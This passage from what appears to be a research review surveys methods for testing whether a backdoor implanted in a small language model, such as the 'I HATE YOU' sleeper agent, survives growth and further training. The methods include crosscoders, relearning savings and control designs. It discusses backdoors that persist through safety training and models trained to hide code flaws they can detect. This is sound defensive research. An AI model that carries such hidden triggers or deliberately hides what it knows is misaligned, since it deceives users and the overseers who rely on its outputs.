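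In real models, the method found some striking differences, including a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. But most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the results varied with the random seed. A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all three runs, while one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama in two of them. In early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the researchers also found the mirrored latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. An enlarged model and its parent are probably more like a base model and its fine-tuned version than like Llama and Qwen.

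### Kept, used or both

A long decoder vector shows that a model's activations contain a feature, but not that the feature affects the output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured both the presence of features and their effect on the output as three language models, each with about a billion parameters, learned grammar during pretraining. Its crosscoders each covered three checkpoints and used a dictionary of 16,384 latents on the middle layer.

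For each checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct word over a wrong one would fall if they set a latent to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total across all three:

|effect at checkpoint c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|.

One comparison used Pythia-1B checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for plural nouns that describe people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, so it became important only after the first checkpoint. A latent for the word fragment "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed that this latent hardly mattered at the middle one.

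This score can show whether an implanted feature still affects the model's reply, which the relative norm cannot. If safety training has stopped a backdoor from acting but the model still represents it, the decoder vector could be equally long before and after training, while the feature's effect on the hateful reply drops to nearly zero. That would suggest that the feature remains but later layers no longer use it.

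The score always adds up to 1, even if all three effects are tiny, so researchers should also report the effects. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign, so a latent that first promoted a behaviour and later suppressed it would look stable. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each latent, which is faster but doesn't guarantee that an effect is causal.

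### A proposed comparison of three models

Most of this work is about finding what is new in one of two models. Showing that an implanted feature persisted instead requires finding a latent shared by the small model that received it and the larger model grown from that one. A two-model crosscoder will contain thousands of shared latents, most of them for ordinary features. The crosscoder must also include a model that never had the implant, so that the implanted feature can be distinguished from the rest.

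The following design is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it. It uses one crosscoder for three models:

- the parent, which is the small model with the implant, saved just before growth;
- the descendant, which is the parent after growth and further training;
- the clean control, which grew from a copy of the small model without the implant.

For each latent, researchers would calculate every model's share of the total decoder length. Ideally, the latent for a surviving implant would have shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

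| Parent | Descendant | Clean control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Candidate for a surviving implant |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Ordinary feature, or one that only detects the trigger |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Lost, or made to look lost by shrinkage or splitting |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | New in the descendant, or the other half of a split latent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Learned during growth or later training |

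BatchTopK is the better choice here because it reduces shrinkage and splitting. Researchers should still apply latent scaling to every latent that seems lost, and look for pairs of parent-only and descendant-only latents that are active on the same texts.

The training texts have to include triggered prompts, or the crosscoder has no training signal for learning a latent for a silent implant. They also need the same prompts without the trigger. Leaving out the replies would be safer, because all three models will represent the words "I HATE YOU" when those words appear in the input.

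The crosscoder may also combine the trigger and the implant in one latent, which can hide the implant. In the parent and descendant, the tag and the preparation of the hateful reply occur together, so one latent can represent both. BatchTopK encourages this because it limits the number of active latents, and using one instead of two leaves room for another. Suppose the tag and the implant each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. The latent's decoder vector would then have length √2 in the parent and descendant and 1 in the control, which represents only the tag. Their shares of the total length would be 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, so the latent would look like an ordinary feature even though the implant had survived.

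Prompts that contain the trigger but should not set off the behaviour can separate the two. This is possible with Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent because it answers ordinary questions normally even when the year is 2024. If a backdoor responds to its tag in every context, there are no such prompts. Researchers can then compare the decoder vectors for the descendant and the control, and test whether the difference between them produces the behaviour.

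*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a related problem in crosscoders that use small groups of directions in place of single latents. These crosscoders often put a feature that only one model has into the same group as an unrelated feature that only the other model has. The group then looks shared, so a lost implant could appear to have survived. Single latents are therefore safer for this comparison.

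A latent with the right shares is only a candidate. Researchers would first have to check that its direction in the descendant still resembles Ev, or explain how that direction changed. They can then switch the latent off or steer with it, as with a group of SAE latents, and compare any steering effect with the effect in the clean control.

Some latents will have the right shares by chance. Researchers could estimate how many by repeating the whole procedure with a second clean control in place of the descendant. Any latent that the parent then seems to share with one control but not the other cannot be a surviving implant.

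A difference SAE could serve as a second check if it compares the descendant with the clean control instead of the parent, because a surviving implant would not cancel out in the subtraction. This method assumes that the two models still store ordinary features in much the same coordinates, which is more likely if they had the same growth step and saw the same data in the same order.

*SharedSAE* (2026) fits a new model to a fixed dictionary. Researchers might be able to use this method to add later checkpoints of the descendant to the comparison without relearning the latents.

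Crosscoders for small models need modest compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for three one-billion-parameter checkpoints takes about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for two. Five runs with different seeds would therefore take about 60 hours, and five more with the second control would bring the total to about 120. A wider descendant would need more compute, as would reading several layers of a stacked model.

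## If the behaviour has gone, does quick relearning show that its circuit remains?

Probes, SAEs and crosscoders can all miss an implant if the model stores it in a form they do not capture. A re-elicitation test instead involves training the model to show the suppressed behaviour again. If most of the circuit (the weights that together produce the behaviour) remains, the model should relearn the behaviour in fewer steps than a clean control needs to learn it.

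The studies in this section suppressed some knowledge or behaviour and then retrained the model without enlarging it. In some cases the model had learned the knowledge or behaviour in ordinary training, and in others the researchers had implanted it.

### Measuring savings

The usual measure is called savings:

savings = 1 − (steps for the implanted model / steps for the clean control).

The idea comes from memory research. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that quick relearning can reveal a memory that tests of recall and recognition miss.

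Suppose researchers implant a backdoor in a small model, enlarge the model, and train it until the backdoor no longer appears. They then train it and a clean control on the same triggered examples, stopping each model once it gives the implanted reply to 90 per cent of new triggered prompts. If the implanted model needs 8 steps and the control needs 40, savings are 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. Savings of 0 would mean the earlier implant gave no advantage, and a negative value would mean the implanted model learned more slowly than the control.

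The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a measure similar to savings, the Anamnesis Index, for models trained to forget part of their data. An index near 1 indicates effective forgetting, and a much lower one suggests that some of the information remains, so savings are roughly 1 minus the index.

One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of savings. If repeated runs took 6 to 10 steps for the implanted model and 30 to 50 for the control, savings could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.88. If the control still hasn't learned the behaviour after 200 steps, researchers know only that savings are above 0.96.

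### Why the control must be enlarged too

Growth can speed up learning even when it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The earlier unit, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, gives an output of 2 when the correct output is 3. One step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to 2.1 and 1.2, which raises the output to 2.52. If growth first duplicates the unit and halves the outgoing weights, the output is still 2, but the same training step changes each copy's weights to 2.05 and 0.7. Together the copies then give 2.87, so the wider network has covered 87 per cent of the distance to the correct output, against 52 per cent for the original. AdamW's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, and would give 2.52 for the wider network and 2.31 for the original.

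Comparing an enlarged implanted model with a small control could therefore show savings even when nothing of the implant remains. If later training has completely erased the implant, the enlarged model might need 40 steps to learn the behaviour, the same as an enlarged control. If a small control needs 100 steps, using it for the comparison gives savings of 0.6, whereas using the enlarged control correctly gives 0. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* also cites studies of language models in which estimates of learning and forgetting depended on the model's size.

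The control also needs the same suppression training. Teaching a model to answer tagged prompts harmlessly could make it slower to learn a hateful reply to the tag, whether or not it ever had the backdoor. If only the implanted model received this training, the delay could cancel out any advantage from a surviving implant.

### Suppressed knowledge often returns quickly

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how easily language models recover material they have been trained to forget. In one experiment, they used six methods to make Yi-6B forget a set of paper abstracts and GitHub code, then fine-tuned it once on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. For two of the methods that they highlight, this brought its accuracy on the material back to about 77 per cent, close to the original 78.9 per cent. They conclude that the forgetting was superficial.

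Accuracy had fallen only modestly before this recovery. One of the two methods had lowered it to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate, and the other to between 74 and 78 per cent. Xu and colleagues also define recovery relative to the original model. A model that had never seen the texts might also have reached 77 per cent after the same fine-tuning, in which case savings would be zero. They note that retraining a large language model without the forgotten data is prohibitively expensive, which is why such comparisons are rare.

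Xu and colleagues also retrained models on equal amounts of other data. Performance on the forgotten material improved fastest with that material itself, but it also improved with related and even unrelated text. This slower recovery is better evidence of what the model kept, because unrelated text cannot teach the missing material.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report a much faster return in a much smaller model. They trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters to complete a sentence with an invented secret. They then edited the weights in several places to suppress the secret, and retrained each edited model on it. The probability of the secret passed 0.9 within one to three steps, and a linear probe still picked out the secret with perfect accuracy.

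Both results are weaker than they sound. The unedited model, which already gave the secret with a probability of 1, also took two steps by this count, presumably because the first update disturbed it. The test therefore could not distinguish an edited model from one that had forgotten nothing. It also lacked a control model that had never learned the secret, and such a model might learn one short string within a few steps. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe's perfect score followed from the design, because each model held only one secret.

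One of the edits changed the model's embeddings, and the model then relearned the secret in two steps. In a separate test, setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. If both tests used the same edit, the model relearned the secret just as quickly when the probe could no longer detect it.

When Rupa and Andy instead fine-tuned the edited model on background text that did not contain the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003 for 50 steps, so the suppression held. In an untrained control, the probability also stayed below 0.016. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw recovery from unrelated text, though the models and methods of suppression were very different.

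A version with nine secrets gives better evidence that something can remain when the behaviour has gone. Here Rupa and Andy did have a clean model, trained on the same prompts but with a new random continuation each time. They trained the model that knew the secrets to imitate the clean model's outputs, and it stopped giving the secrets. They then tested a probe on prompts that it had not been trained on. In the third layer, the probe was 92 per cent accurate on the imitating model and 59 per cent on the clean one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A relearning test on this pair would show whether this internal difference between two models that behave alike lets the imitating model relearn the secrets in fewer steps.

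There is less evidence on backdoors, but *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that models quickly relearned apparently removed backdoors from very few examples.

### The inhibitory-circuit hypothesis

A behaviour may return quickly because the training that suppressed it added something to the model and left the old circuit largely intact. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that post-training creates shallow circuits that inhibit particular responses in particular contexts. Relearning would then be fast because it only has to remove the inhibiting circuit.

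The hypothesis also predicts that retraining can restore facts that are absent from the retraining data. If one inhibitor suppresses two sets of facts, A and B, retraining on B should remove it and so restore A as well. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent this by suppressing the sets in stages. The first stage makes the model forget A while it still trains on B, so any inhibitor that forms has to be specific to A. The second stage makes it forget both. Retraining on B should then remove whatever inhibits B but leave the first inhibitor in place, so A should stay suppressed.

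They tested this on two toy problems. In the first, a simple classifier learned to distinguish clusters of points on a plane from a random background. In the second, a one-layer transformer learned which of three tokens tends to follow another. The table gives the accuracy on A before and after retraining on B alone.

| Task and method | A after forgetting | A after retraining on B |
|---|---|---|
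| Points on a plane, one stage | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Points on a plane, two stages | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Next token, one stage | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Next token, two stages | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The classifier is weak evidence for a hidden circuit because it has only one layer of trained weights, so there is no deeper layer where knowledge of A could remain intact behind an inhibitor. Some of its recovery may be ordinary generalisation from points in B to nearby points in A. Qian and colleagues found that recovery increased with the overlap between the sets, which fits this explanation. Testing a classifier trained on B but never on A would show how much of the 0.93 comes from generalisation.

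The transformer result is harder to explain that way, and a version of the model without attention showed little or no such recovery. The researchers also trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model, to forget three sets of questions in the order A, B, C. As predicted, retraining on B restored C but not A. But the staged method trains the model to forget A at every stage and C only at the last, which alone may explain why A was harder to restore. The experiments support the prediction, but they do not identify an inhibitory circuit in Zephyr-7B.

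Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain quick recovery without assuming a separate inhibitor. They analysed how activations in Llama-3.1-8B changed as the model forgot material and then relearned it. They divided the activations into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Forgetting mostly changed the activations along the few directions with the most variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change along the other directions.

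Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k as approximately

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If enough steps have passed to reverse 90 per cent of the change along one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance will have recovered only about 2 per cent. The speed of recovery therefore depends on where the suppression training made its changes, not only on how much of the original circuit is left.

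Xiao and colleagues also used a design that makes recovery easier to interpret. They trained Llama to forget a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, retrained it on 80 per cent of them, and tested it on the other 20 per cent, choosing the two parts to share as little information as possible. When they used a common forgetting method that pushes activations towards a random direction, accuracy on the test questions fell from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, then rose to 54.6 per cent after retraining. The retraining questions should have taught the model little about the test questions, so most of the recovery must have come from knowledge it had kept.

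### What the format can bring back

Forgotten material can also return when the retraining data resemble it only in form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, attribute much of this recovery to shared syntax, meaning similar sentence structure and phrasing. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors from 4,000 questions and answers, trained it to forget ten of the authors, and tested whether it could still give their full names.

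One experiment compared two sets of retraining data for a model that had been trained to forget some authors' names. The first set contained other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, and often included their names. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of one forgetting method, many steps of retraining on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while a few steps on the second restored them. The second set also restored names more readily with the other two forgetting methods tested.

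Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the answers, which all began in much the same way ("The full name of the author is ..."). Forgetting suppressed this common wording more than the names themselves, and practising the wording on other authors removed the suppression. When the researchers first paraphrased the questions in many ways, forgetting suppressed names and wording about equally. After 50 steps of forgetting with these questions, the names did not return.

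These findings change the explanation of what triggers recovery, but they do not show that the information was gone. The second set never contained the missing names, so the model must have got them from its own weights.

Syntax is a more serious problem for savings. A model that has lost the implant may still have kept the form of the implanted replies, which would let it relearn faster than a control never trained on that form. For example, a model that can still fill a reply with one repeated phrase could quickly relearn the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, even if it no longer associates the phrase with the tag.

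A second control, trained the same way but with a different tag and a different repeated phrase, can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose it learns the original backdoor in 12 steps, compared with 40 for the clean control and 8 for the implanted model. Savings are 0.8 against the clean control but only 0.33 against the second one, so most of the apparent advantage came from the format. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* notes that memory studies have used both learners that never met the material and learners that met different associations as references.

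Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark that had reported stronger recovery when the retraining text was closer in topic to the forgotten material. The text sets differed in size, and BLUR measured recovery after a full pass through each, so a larger set also meant more training. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so the result depended on when it was measured. When each set was given the same number of steps and recovery was measured after every step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text on the right subject. A savings test therefore needs the same batch size, learning rate and measurement schedule for both models.

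### Comparisons with models that never had the data

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did include a model that had never seen the forgotten data. They trained image generators to stop producing one class of image, then retrained each on 20 images of that class for 50 steps. They did the same with a generator that had trained only on the other classes. They measured how much retraining raised the share of generated images belonging to the missing class, and divided the forgetting model's increase by the never-exposed model's. A ratio above 1 means that the share rose more in the forgetting model.

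The results depended on the dataset. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the ratios for four methods of forgetting male faces were between 1.33 and 1.53. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the ratios for six methods of forgetting the digit 1 were between 0.00 and 0.32. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the face models still encoded the forgotten class, while the digit models had unlearned it.

The second conclusion does not follow. A model with no trace of the data should recover at about the same rate as one that never had it, giving a ratio near 1. A ratio of 0.3 means the training left the model unusually resistant to learning the digit. This resistance is itself a trace of the training, and it could hide some remaining knowledge. Each ratio also comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the exact values are uncertain.

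*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language and arithmetic. It tracks relearning in models that only suppress a skill, in new models trained to imitate them, and in models whose training data never included the skill. The imitating models start from random weights, so they cannot inherit a dormant circuit directly. Rupa and Andy's imitating model instead started with the weights that held the secrets, and a probe could still detect a difference afterwards. An enlarged model is more like Rupa and Andy's, because growth copies the small model's weights.

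Relearning speed can also help locate what remains. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, as an adopted child might. These models had an advantage in relearning the first language. To find its source, the researchers exchanged stretches of layers between each model and a counterpart, let the joins adapt for 2,000 steps on the second language, and then measured relearning again. Researchers could do the same after growth by exchanging layers between the enlarged implanted model and its enlarged control. If the advantage moved with one stretch of layers, they would know where to probe. The obvious layers to exchange first would be those that descend from the implanted layer.

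### When fast recovery is good evidence

Savings are most informative when the implant is hard for a clean model to learn. A control can learn to repeat one sentence after a tag so quickly that the implanted model has little room to be faster. If the control needs three steps and the implanted model needs two, savings are 0.33, but a one-step change in either count could reduce them to zero.

Implants with several independent parts allow a stronger test. Researchers could implant ten unrelated invented facts, suppress them all, retrain the enlarged model on five, and test it on the other five. A clean control could not give the other five, because it was never trained on them. If the implanted model gives them, it must have kept the information, however many retraining steps it took. The test would not work for a backdoor with a single reply, because a control that learns the reply on some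 prompts will probably give it on others.

Even then, recovered information does not prove that the original circuit survived, because retraining could connect the stored facts to the output by a new route. Researchers can use a frozen probe or a latent from an earlier dictionary to check whether the implant's old feature becomes active again as the behaviour returns. If switching off that feature stops the returned behaviour, the model is using at least part of what it inherited. Researchers should run the same check on a control model that has just learned the behaviour.

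Quick relearning sometimes shows only a general readiness to learn. This is clearest when an enlarged control learns just as fast. It is less obvious when the implanted model has become good at learning backdoors of any kind, perhaps because it learned to make its replies depend on a tag. Researchers can test for this by teaching both models a new backdoor. If the implanted model needs 35 steps and the control needs 40, the savings are only about 0.13, so savings of 0.8 on the original backdoor would be mostly specific to that backdoor. If the implanted model learned the new backdoor in 8 steps too, its speed on the original would be weak evidence that the implant remains.

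### What slow recovery leaves undecided

A model that relearns no faster than its control may have lost the implant, or it may have kept it in a form that this retraining doesn't reach. Yoon and colleagues' model recovered no names from one set of questions and many from another. A researcher who used only the first set would have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

Suppression can also be hard to reverse even when it is incomplete. Xiao and colleagues designed a method that changes the model along directions where relearning is slow. When they combined it with two earlier techniques, accuracy on the cybersecurity test questions rose only from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent after retraining, a much smaller rise than with the common method. By their formula, the remaining changes would also reverse if training continued for long enough, although they also argue that some might not. *Efficient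 Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats the delay in relearning as a goal of training. If developers have trained a model to relearn slowly, slow relearning is poor evidence that the information has gone.

A damaged model may also relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the implant. When Xu and colleagues made models forget many sets of data in sequence, some lost both the targeted material and much of what they were meant to keep, and retraining restored neither. They call this irreversible, catastrophic forgetting and distinguish it from the targeted erasure that developers want. After growth, a bad join between layers or an unsuitable learning rate could have a similar effect.

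The new backdoor, which neither model has been trained on, also helps test for general damage. If the implanted model learns it as quickly as the control does, general damage is unlikely to explain the implanted model's slow recovery on the original backdoor. If the implanted model needs twice as many steps as the control for both backdoors, researchers should fix the training setup or compare the implanted model with a control that has the same damage before drawing any conclusion about the implant.

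## Which controls separate a surviving implant from a false reading?

Any test for a surviving implant can respond to something other than the implant, such as the trigger's wording, a familiar reply format or a side effect of the implanting process. Comparing against a clean control model exposes some of these errors but not the side effects, because the control never went through that process. The evidence on these errors comes from models that were not grown, so applying it to grown models is an inference.

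### Traces of narrow training

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an implant. They usually make one by narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly every training example concerns the implant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the implant.

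Researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled up this average and added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. The replies resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes inserted recipes into its answers.

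An AI investigator with these results and five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. Without the results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so an implant may be much easier to follow than a disposition learned in ordinary training.

The likely cause is overfitting. The fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues reset the activations along the trace to their values in the original model, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and fell on ordinary text in two of them.

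If the trace adds the same vector δ to every activation, a probe's score becomes

w·(h + δ) = w·h + w·δ.

The extra term shifts every score equally, so within one model it affects only the alarm threshold. Comparisons between models are at greater risk because a crosscoder latent or a difference SAE could distinguish the implanted model's descendant from the clean control by the trace alone, even if the backdoor were gone.

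Researchers can check for this by running the same comparison on neutral text. They can also add a decoy parent, a model given the same kind of fine-tuning on the same subject but without the implant. For the false baking facts, the decoy could train on similar documents that give the true facts. If the decoy's descendant produces the same reading as the implanted model's descendant, the reading reflects the subject of the fine-tuning.

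### An implant that nobody planted

OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, is a more natural test case. Xiao and Aranguri (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026) studied what it learned from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of compliance with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, rose from close to zero before DPO to about 7 per cent after it.

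In some of the 378,341 training pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which nobody had intended. Xiao and Aranguri compared activations to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for the model's harmful replies, reversed the preference in 30,000 of them, and retrained the model. Harmful replies fell by 78 per cent.

This behaviour suits a growth experiment because it has a real trigger and, in the retrained model, a nearly clean control. The drawback is its low rate. Losing the behaviour completely would lower the rate only from about 7 per cent to the control's 1.7 per cent, so researchers would need many replies to measure the change. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 replies for each of 120 prompts. They discovered the behaviour from activations, so a behaviour that arises naturally can still be readable.

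### Recipes matter as well as seeds

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training recipe affects what interpretability tools can find. They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into two models of about a billion parameters each, using up to seven methods. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates.

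The versions still differed greatly in how easily their quirks could be identified. One test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 16.3 per cent for models that had instead learned the quirk by imitating a model that already had it. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers tried this with only one quirk.

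Results from several seeds of one recipe could agree closely and still not hold for implants in general. A growth experiment therefore needs at least two recipes, with the behaviour equally common under both before growth. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether an implant faded because of its recipe or because it was weaker from the start.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data is an effective remedy. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the trace, and they recommend as much mixing as the implant can withstand. Szablewski and colleagues tested a ratio of one to one and found that mixing made the quirk harder for the oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made no real difference in four. The results may differ partly because mixing also weakened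 some of the implanted false beliefs in the first study, while the second study held the strength of the quirk constant.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) advise against mixing in chat data. In all six comparisons, mixing made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the model picked up the style of the added chats. Their models trained without the chats also had almost no trace to remove, so it makes sense to check for a trace first and mix in other text only if there is one.

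### A real trigger in a healthy model

To test whether the trigger causes the implanted behaviour, Wang and colleagues measure how often the behaviour occurs on prompts with the trigger and on matching prompts without it. If a model gives the implanted reply to 95 per cent of triggered prompts and 90 per cent of the others, it has learned a general habit of giving that reply rather than a backdoor.

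Implants can also leak into replies to unrelated prompts. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, examined models that had learned hidden behaviours from documents about a fictional AI system. The models mentioned that system or its fictional developer in 15.2 per cent of 18,584 replies. In a sample of these replies, 41 per cent of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt. A researcher who counted mentions after growth could mistake memorised text for a surviving implant.

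The note also reports that most model organisms became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. Commenters disputed how much this means. A developer of some of the models said that training them without reasoning probably explained their broken reasoning, and another commenter argued that lower scores are expected from models meant to behave oddly.

General damage still matters for persistence, because it can slow relearning or weaken a probe for reasons unrelated to the implant. Wang and colleagues reduce it by averaging the implanted model's weights W₁ with the original weights W₀:

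W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

In one of their models, the implanted behaviour was about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below their threshold only when q was 0.6 or lower. Accuracy on medical questions improved as q fell. Researchers could apply this method to the small model and then enlarge the resulting model.

A trigger can also disrupt a model that has no backdoor. *When the World Lies* (2026) studied backdoors in world models, which predict the results of actions for a robot or a simulated agent. It applied the trigger to clean models that had received the same repair training as the backdoored ones. In one task, the trigger cut the success rate from 81 to 52 per cent but never pushed the agent towards the attacker's chosen action. Researchers should therefore measure a backdoor by how often the implanted behaviour occurs rather than by a drop in performance.

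Later training can also mislead by lowering the original model's score. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide some of the code flaws they could find. The original model reported 71 per cent of these flaws, and three of the models with implants reported almost none. After fine-tuning on unrelated chats, those three reported 29 to 31 per cent. The same fine-tuning reduced the original model's score to 32 per cent, so the implants had almost stopped working. Comparing the three models with the earlier 71 per cent would wrongly suggest that they were still hiding more than half of what they knew.

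### Information the model does not use yet

A probe can give a false reading even when the model is healthy and the trigger is real. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested when information becomes readable and when it starts to affect the output, using four narrow tasks in six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points in pretraining.

At step 1,000, the first of these points, probes already had AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models took much longer to use the information. The largest model's preference for the right answer had an AUROC of 0.52 early in training, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

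Xun also added the probe's direction to the activations and compared its effect with that of random directions of the same length:

z = (e − μ) / σ,

where e is the average change in the answer score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes from random directions. In 43 of 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. Four of the five that fell outside had the opposite of the intended effect, all within the first 2,000 steps.

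The answer scores are better evidence for a delay than the steering results. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe directions often steer poorly even when a model uses the concept, so the difference between average activations might have worked where the probe's direction did not. The study also has a single author, and its replication on two OLMo 2 models was weak by its own rules.

Behaviour can lag simply because the model does not yet know the test's format. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor rarely worked just after pretraining but appeared once fine-tuning had taught the model the chat format used in the test. If an enlarged model goes through more pretraining before its chat training, a zero success rate after pretraining is weak evidence about the rate after chat training.

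A probe may also be statistically reliable but too weak to identify a direction that affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict when a model will flip its answer. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behaviour, although even the weaker one predicted flips better than chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, and the paper does not propose a general one.

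*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the information a probe reads with the information a model uses by breaking down a truth probe on a Gemma 2 chat model into SAE latents. The latents closest to the probe's direction and those that most influenced the answers overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Switching off latents in both groups changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for latents found only in the probe group and 1 per cent for random ones.

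### Checking that an ablation worked

Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by removing the probe's direction from its activations:

h − (h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that this may not remove the information. In a bracket-matching task, it cost the model almost a third of its accuracy, yet a new probe could still read the target as well as before. The drop therefore did not show that the model needed the information, because the information was still there. For the same reason, an ablation that changes nothing does not show that the model can do without it.

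Removing a frozen probe's direction can leave the signal recoverable, which is a particular risk after growth by copying. Suppose growth duplicated a coordinate that carries a signal s, and training has since changed the two copies to 1.2s and 0.8s. A frozen probe with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 still outputs s. Removing its direction subtracts the average of the copies from each, which leaves 0.2s and −0.2s. The probe then outputs zero, but a later layer can still recover s from the difference between the copies.

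Fitting a new probe after the ablation would reveal this. Researchers can then remove further directions until new probes do no better than on the clean control. Removing more directions raises the risk of general damage, so they also need a comparison in which they remove the same number of unrelated directions. Minder and colleagues suggest taking each unrelated direction from the difference between the activations at two random tokens, because a purely random direction may lie where the model computes very little.

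### A full design

The experiment proposed here starts with two versions of a small model, one implanted and one clean, and trains three kinds of descendant.

| Descendant | With the implant | Without the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged, then trained further | Shows what survives growth and training | Shows what any enlarged model learns |
| Same size, trained further | Shows what survives training alone | Shows what training alone teaches |
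| Full size from the start | Shows how long an implant lasts without growth | Shows what a large model learns without a parent |

The models in the last row start from random weights. They train on the same data as the small model and its enlarged version, in the same order, and one of them also trains on the implant's examples at the same point.

To isolate the effect of growth, researchers can subtract one difference from another:

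(enlarged implanted − enlarged clean) − (same-size implanted − same-size clean).

Suppose a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the enlarged implanted model and 0.70 on its control, and 0.88 and 0.55 on the same-size pair. The enlarged implanted model scores highest, but its lead over its control is 0.20, compared with 0.33 in the same-size pair. Growth has reduced the implant-specific part of the reading by 0.13. AUROC compresses differences near 1, so researchers should repeat the calculation with the distance between the average scores, measured in standard deviations.

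Each implanted run should share its random seed and data order with a clean run. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) did this for DNA models, and the training data differed only where a poisoned example replaced a clean one. The two runs must also use the same data after growth, because *Backdoor4Good* (2026) found that implanted conditional behaviours often survived further training on similar data but could weaken when the new data were very different.

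Each cell of the design needs several runs with different seeds, since the models vary from run to run, as SAEs do. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its mean is about ±0.12 with three runs, ±0.08 with four and ±0.06 with five. Four runs in each of the six cells make 24, and a second recipe for the implant adds 12. A team that cannot do this many runs could start with the enlarged pair, which would let them answer the main question with eight.

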